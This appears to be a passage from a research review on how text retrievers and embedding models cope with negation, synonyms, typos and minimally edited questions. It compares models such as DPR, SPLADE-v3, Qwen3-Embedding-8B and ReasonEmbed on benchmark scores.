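Sensitivity to negation can help a model in one task and hurt it in another. Fact-checkers need the same article for "Covid-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu" and for its negation, so a search should ignore the "not". When Magomere and colleagues added a single negation in their fact-checking study, the retrieval score of sentence-t5-large dropped by 27 points, while that of all-mpnet-base-v2 did not drop. Yet sentence-t5-large had the best overall score of the 29 models in *Sentence Smith*, where models should notice negation.

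For factual questions, a retriever should change its results when a new wording changes the answer, and keep them when it doesn't. None of these studies tests both requirements on the same questions. Results for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which several of them test, come closest to a combined picture. It distinguishes names almost perfectly but has trouble with attributes and relations. It handles typing errors fairly well but loses accuracy when a synonym replaces a word. It therefore does better than DPR on both requirements but fully meets neither.

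### Current retrievers and the edited questions

Retrievers have improved a lot on ordinary searches since DPR. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, which compared 33 retrievers in September 2026, found that NV-Embed-v2 did best on four of seven data sets, though it was slow to process each query. SPLADE-v3 came close with much less computation and did best on MS MARCO. SPLADE-v3 uses a neural network to give each text a weight for every word in its vocabulary, including related words the text doesn't contain, and then searches with a keyword index. GritLM did best at following instructions.

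A model that ranks high in such a comparison may still be insensitive to small edits. SPLADE-v3 scored only 9.9% on NevIR, little better than DPR. *Sentence Smith* found a correlation of only 0.54 between models' rankings on small edits and their rankings on MTEB, the standard benchmark for embedding models.

Specialised training can also make a retriever worse at other tasks. The table gives NDCG@10, multiplied by 100, for five of the retrievers that Li and colleagues compared. Quora tests whether a retriever finds duplicates of a question, and BRIGHT consists of complex queries that require reasoning.

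| Retriever | Natural Questions | Quora | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 29.5 | 76.9 | 14.5 |
| Contriever | 49.8 | 86.4 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 64.9 | 89.0 | 22.7 |
| Linq | 70.4 | 90.2 | 24.2 |
| ReasonEmbed | 60.7 | 48.5 | 37.9 |

ReasonEmbed, which was trained for reasoning, leads on BRIGHT by a wide margin but is far worse than BM25 at finding duplicate questions, a task that requires recognising rewordings. Training a retriever on a narrow set of contrasts may therefore make it worse at recognising them.

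NevIR is the only test of small changes in meaning that uses questions, and it covers only negation. The study of typing errors and synonyms also uses real queries, but its edits don't change which passages are correct. None of these studies includes Zhang and colleagues' minimally edited questions, so they provide only indirect evidence of how a current retriever would do on those questions.

That evidence covers some edits better than others. Nouns account for 28% of the edits in the GPT set, and changes of object were the easiest caption edits for recent embedding models. Replacing a word with its opposite accounts for 22.5%, and both *Sentence Smith* and *ALEE* found that embedding models often miss such changes. Numbers, ordinals and dates make up another 30%, and none of the tests has a category for them. A current retriever would very probably beat DPR's top-1 accuracy of 31.5% on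 the GPT set, if only because it is much better at ordinary searches. It is harder to predict whether the gap in accuracy between ordinary and edited questions has narrowed.

Zhang and colleagues edited questions that DPR had trained on, so the edited questions would be less likely to mislead a retriever that had never trained on the originals. A comparison would therefore need to separate retrievers trained on Natural Questions from the rest, and to report accuracy on both the original and edited questions. Running each retriever with and without a cross-encoder would also show how many of the remaining errors come from ranking the candidates in the wrong order and how many from passages that the search never found.
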